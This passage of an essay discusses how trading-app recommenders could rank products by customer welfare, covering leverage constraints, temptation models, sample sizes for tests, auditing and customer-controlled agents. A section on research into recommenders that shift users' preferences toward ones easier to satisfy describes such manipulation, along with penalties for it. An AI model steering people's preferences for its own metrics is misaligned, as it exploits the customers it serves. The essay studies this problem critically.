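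**Later regret.** In a 2024 survey that Gathergood and colleagues cite, two in five investors had regretted buying a "hyped" investment. A broker could ask its own customers the same question, but people tend to judge decisions by their results. They may regret buying an index fund just before a crash but not betting the rent on an option that paid off. It would help to ask before the result is known, for example by checking the next morning whether the customer would place the same trade again. The broker would also have to survey people who had closed their accounts. Even then, it could send soothing messages after losses, which could lower reported regret without helping anyone.

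A recommender could aim to prevent large losses, using, for example, Gathergood and colleagues' threshold of 2% of income. They reached similar conclusions at 5% and 10%. This target covers the most harmful outcomes but ignores someone who loses 1.9% of their income in every period. It also leaves out losses on open positions, so a system trained on it could learn to promote products that people are reluctant to sell at a loss. Income also isn't always a good guide to what people can afford to lose. A retired person with a small pension and £500,000 in savings can easily absorb a loss of £1,000.

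Any of these measures becomes less reliable once a system trains on it, because the system may find ways to improve the score without making customers better off. A broker could reduce this danger by training the system on costs and fit with customers' goals, and using regret and large losses only to check the results.

### Putting welfare into the ranking

The mildest change is to add welfare to the existing score:

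**score = revenue + w × customer welfare**

In the earlier invented ranking, showing an index fund earned the broker an expected 0.4p and benefited the customer by 8p. Showing a leveraged position earned the broker 12p and cost the customer 36p. The fund ranks first once w is above 0.26, which means the broker treats a £1 loss to the customer as more than 26p of lost revenue.

That result depends on predicting the customer's loss correctly. If the model predicts a loss of £2 from each leveraged trade instead of £12, the fund ranks first only when w is above 0.83. Such errors are especially likely at the top of a list, because a model that scores thousands of products will overestimate some, and those are the most likely to rank first. A 2x technology fund that has existed only in a rising market could easily be overestimated. Removing revenue from the score would end the conflict of interest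 but wouldn't correct these errors.

A broker can avoid having to estimate welfare by using a hard constraint that removes leveraged products before the model ranks anything, unless the customer has searched for or asked about them. Some firms in the FCA's 2025 review already define "negative target markets", groups of customers whose needs a product doesn't suit, to help keep those customers away from complex or risky products. A broker could also use these definitions to decide who should never see a promotion for leverage.

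The constraint has to cover options and leveraged funds as well as CFDs, or the model may promote whichever products are left out. It also needs a strict definition of "asked". If a chatbot says "Would you like to see ways to increase your returns?", a customer who replies "yes" hasn't asked for leverage. One drawback of the constraint is that someone with most of their money in one share might never learn that an option could protect it. The app could explain hedging in its help pages, which would reach fewer people but wouldn't push anyone into a trade.

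### Separating impulse from considered choice

Recommenders outside finance have the same difficulty, and some researchers have tried to separate what people value from what tempts them. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give each item a lasting value *u* and an immediate appeal *v*. The user picks the option with the highest score:

**choice score = λu + (1 − λ)v**

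Here λ is the weight that the user gives to lasting value when choosing. The options always include something outside the app. For an invented trader with λ at 0.4, they might look like this:

| Option | Lasting value (u) | Temptation (v) | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index fund | 2 | 1 | 1.4 |
| One company's shares | −0.5 | 4 | 2.2 |
| Leveraged position | −4 | 8 | 3.2 |
| Outside the app: leave the money in cash | 0 | 0 | 0 |
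| Outside the app: online casino | −6 | 7 | 1.8 |

If the app shows both the fund and the leveraged position, the trader picks the leveraged position. If it shows only the fund and the alternative is cash, the trader picks the fund. But if the alternative is the casino, the fund isn't tempting enough, and the app would do better to show the single company's shares. If the outside option is better than anything in the app, the app should recommend nothing. Recommending only worthy things doesn't work if people ignore them. Anwar and colleagues mention one author's first DVD from Netflix, the nearly four-hour "Lawrence of Arabia", which the author returned unwatched four months later.

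A broker could abuse this reasoning by claiming that its customers would otherwise gamble. To support that claim, it would need evidence of what they would do instead, and the betting studies described earlier offer little.

Anwar and colleagues estimate the two values by combining people's choices with their ratings. They assume that people give more weight to lasting value when they rate something than when they choose it. Their method did better than recommenders that ignored temptation, both in simulations and on a set of film ratings. Trades are harder to rate than films because a trader's rating a week later may mostly reflect luck, whereas a viewer knows by the end whether a film was worth watching.

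*System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) looks instead at when users come back. "System 2" is psychologists' term for slow, deliberate thinking. In the paper's model, an impulsive session makes another visit much more likely for a short time, while a useful session has a weaker effect that lasts longer. Suppose each kind of session leads to half an extra visit in total, but the impulsive effect decays at a rate of 1 per day and the useful effect at 0.05 per day. After a week, the useful session is adding nearly 40 times as much to the chance of a visit as the impulsive one. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, records of visits are enough to separate the two effects, but it tests the method only on synthetic data.

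Return visits would probably be a poor guide to an investor's welfare in a trading app. A contented index-fund investor may stay away for months, while someone with a leveraged position has to keep checking it, and someone chasing losses may come back every day for a year. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't cover long-term addiction. They also cite work by Stray and others on how recommenders can fail to match users' goals, and a trading app that optimised return visits could be another example.

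### When the app changes how much risk people want

A recommender trained on long-term engagement can gain by changing its users' preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose predicting such changes before launch and penalising them in training. Their penalised system has to score well by three standards: users' current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed if the system had shown them items at random. With simulated users, the results were:

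| Total score, judged by | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The penalty reduced engagement by 30%, but users ended up with things they would have valued at the start. The researchers designed the simulation to reward manipulation, and they expect real people to be more complicated.

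A broker could apply the same penalty when customers who joined to buy index funds begin to want 10:1 leverage. A group of customers who receive no recommendations would be a better baseline than a group who receive random ones, because if half of an app's products carry leverage, random recommendations will promote it too. The penalty could also discourage useful learning, for example when a 25-year-old with a pension in cash realises that shares might suit them.

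*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) asks which of a person's preferences should count when those preferences change. Suppose a system adds up a customer's satisfaction at each moment. A cautious saver might hate the first few leveraged trades but come to love them. The later enjoyment would outweigh the early discomfort, so the system would count turning the saver into a gambler as a success. Judging everything by initial preferences prevents this, but it can hold people to preferences they have outgrown. Someone who joined as a reckless 19-year-old would still get leveraged suggestions at 40.

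The paper compares eight standards and finds that each one either allows influence people may not want or is too cautious, often to the point of doing nothing. Too much caution about promoting leverage seems less harmful than too little, because customers who want leverage can still ask for it.

### How many customers a test needs

Suppose a broker wants to know whether a new ranking raises customers' yearly returns by one percentage point. If individual returns have a standard deviation of 40 points, which is about the volatility of a typical share in the study of push messages by Arnold and colleagues, the number of customers needed in each group is:

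**n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (40 ÷ 1)² ≈ 25,000**

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The number needed depends heavily on what the broker measures:

| Measure | Difference to detect | Customers per group |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly return, standard deviation of 40 points | 1 point | 25,000 |
| Yearly return, standard deviation of 80 points | 1 point | 100,000 |
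| Share of customers with a large loss | From 7% to 8% | 11,000 |
| Yearly trading costs as a share of the account, standard deviation of 5 points | 1 point | 400 |

The standard deviations are assumptions, but leverage generally makes returns more variable, so a difference of a given size is hardest to detect among the customers most at risk.

Customers' returns also move together, which the formula ignores. Random assignment cancels out market movements that affect both groups equally, but a new ranking may change how much risk people take. Suppose it leads one group to hold an extra 10% of its money in an index with volatility of 16%. The gap between the groups will then vary by about 1.6 points from year to year, however many customers take part. The broker would need about 20 years of results to detect a one-point difference despite that variation. It can shorten the wait by subtracting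 the market's effect on each account, but it then has to estimate each customer's market exposure correctly.

A broker could measure a feature's effect on trading years before its effect on customers' wealth. The FCA's 2024 experiment, with about 1,800 people for each version of the app, detected an 11% rise in trades after five minutes of trading. Real accounts vary more, so a test on them would need larger groups. Because trades are so quick to measure, they are a tempting target even for well-meaning engineers. Costs are a better target, because they are almost as quick to measure and every extra pound of cost leaves the customer a pound poorer.

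### Do brokers test for harm?

None of the firms that Gathergood and colleagues studied had tested how their engagement features affected returns or large losses. This finding dates from 2022, before the Consumer Duty, and covers only several of Britain's largest platforms. The firms may have tested the features' effect on clicks or sign-ups, which the researchers didn't ask about.

By 2025, some firms were collecting useful data. The FCA's review found firms that tracked how many customers passed or failed their appropriateness tests, and it suggested checking whether people who failed at first went on to trade differently. A few firms also let customers see analyses of their own trading. Neither practice shows what effect a feature has on customers.

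SIFMA, a US securities industry group, has argued that engagement features are a natural development of ordinary customer service and need no extra testing rules. Bonabi (2026) reports and rejects this argument in *Your Trading App Looks Like a Gambling Shop. Regulators Have Noticed*, but he runs a company that sells compliance software. Testing does cost money, and a small broker may have only enough customers to detect large effects.

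But guessing how a feature will affect investors is unreliable. The OSC expected its leaderboard to increase trading, because leaderboards raise engagement in other kinds of app, but it reduced trading. The regulator now encourages platforms to run their own randomised tests and to look for both harms and benefits, such as better diversification.

### Who decides how much risk is too much?

Some people want risk, and they may have good reasons. A broker that refused to sell leverage to an informed adult who could afford the loss would be making a decision that normally belongs to the customer. An app that merely declines to promote leverage leaves that decision with the customer, who can still search for a CFD, and the app has to put something at the top of the screen anyway. Jesse and Jannach describe a recipe app that could list the unhealthy dishes a user likes but highlight a healthier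 one. Similarly, when a customer searches for a 2x fund, a trading app could show that fund and highlight the unleveraged version beside it.

Respect for people's choices matters most when they understand what they are choosing. In a 2021 survey cited by Gathergood and colleagues, half of the people who held high-risk investments without advice didn't see losing some money as a risk.

A broker allowed to define welfare could decide that it means buying the broker's own funds, and a limit based on income could reserve worthwhile risks for the rich. Human advisers don't always reflect their clients' wishes either. Feng and colleagues cite a study of Canadian households in which advisers' characteristics, such as how they invested their own money, explained more of the variation in clients' portfolios than the clients' age or risk tolerance did. The advised portfolios cost about 2.5% a year,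 roughly 1.5 percentage points more than comparable funds. A single model that served millions of people could spread its biases to far more portfolios than any adviser could.

Customers could instead set the objective themselves. Each customer could state a goal, the most they are willing to lose, in pounds, and whether the app may ever suggest leverage. Researchers are working on tools for controlling recommenders in everyday language, such as *CTRL-Rec* (2025). With such a tool, a customer might type "stop showing me shares just because they moved a lot today".

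Some evidence from outside finance suggests that people like getting what they say they want. In a study of Twitter by Milli and others, cited by Anwar and colleagues, users were more satisfied with political posts selected according to their stated preferences than with posts selected for engagement.

Stricter limits should take effect at once, and looser ones only after a day or more, so that a customer can't undo a calm decision in a moment of excitement. The default also matters because many people will never change it. "No leverage suggestions" is safer because a customer who dislikes it can change it with a few taps, while the opposite default could cost someone their savings before they noticed it.

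These settings would achieve little if the broker could still favour products that earn it more money. A legal duty of loyalty would forbid that, and an outside auditor could partly check compliance using a copy of the system. The auditor would change how much the broker earns from a product while keeping the customer's costs the same. If the product's rank changes, the ranking depends on the broker's revenue.

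A system trained on the number of trades would pass this test, so the auditor would need other evidence. The auditor could submit invented customer profiles with different goals and count how often the system recommends leverage to each. The auditor could also compare the costs and losses of real customers who receive recommendations with those of a random group who don't. Feng and colleagues include loyalty and auditability in their principles for AI financial planning, but they don't test whether either improves results.

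If the investor chose and paid for their own agent, its provider would have less reason to favour the broker. The agent could read the broker's alerts and pass on only those that fit the investor's instructions. At £5 a month, it would cost 0.6% a year of a £10,000 account but 6% of a £1,000 account. On the larger account, it might save that much by preventing a few unnecessary trades. The provider could still have conflicts of interest, because it may benefit from flattering customers so that they renew, and a broker could offer it commission for sending trades.

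### When a customer knowingly asks for leverage

Suppose Maya has £60,000 in savings and three years' experience with CFDs. She asks her agent to put £500 of margin into a stock-index CFD at 20:1, and says she can afford to lose it. The agent should first tell her, in pounds, that a fall of about 2.5% in the index would close the position and lose her about £250. It could add that with the same £500 at 5:1, the position would stay open through a much larger fall. If she still wants 20:1, the agent should place exactly that order, without repeating the warning or quietly making the position smaller.

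Dana asked her agent to "make my money grow fast" but never mentioned leverage, so she needs a different response. Before it names any product, the agent should ask what the money is for and how much she can afford to lose, and it shouldn't be the first to suggest leverage. If Dana then asks for an option, understands that she could lose the whole premium and can afford that loss, her request is as valid as Maya's.

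A customer's instructions can also conflict. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman who asks an AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and help her order fast food. They don't find a general rule for deciding which request the assistant should follow.

A delay agreed in advance can settle most such cases involving leverage. Suppose Maya tells her agent in January to refuse leverage on any day when she has lost money, and to wait until the next morning before accepting a change to that rule. One afternoon in March, after losing money that day, she asks for 20:1 leverage. The agent should refuse, because she made the rule for this situation. If she still wants to drop the rule the next morning, the agent should let her, since a decision she made in January shouldn't bind her forever. She could also place the trade herself that afternoon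 through another broker's app, so the rule can help her only if she wants to keep it.
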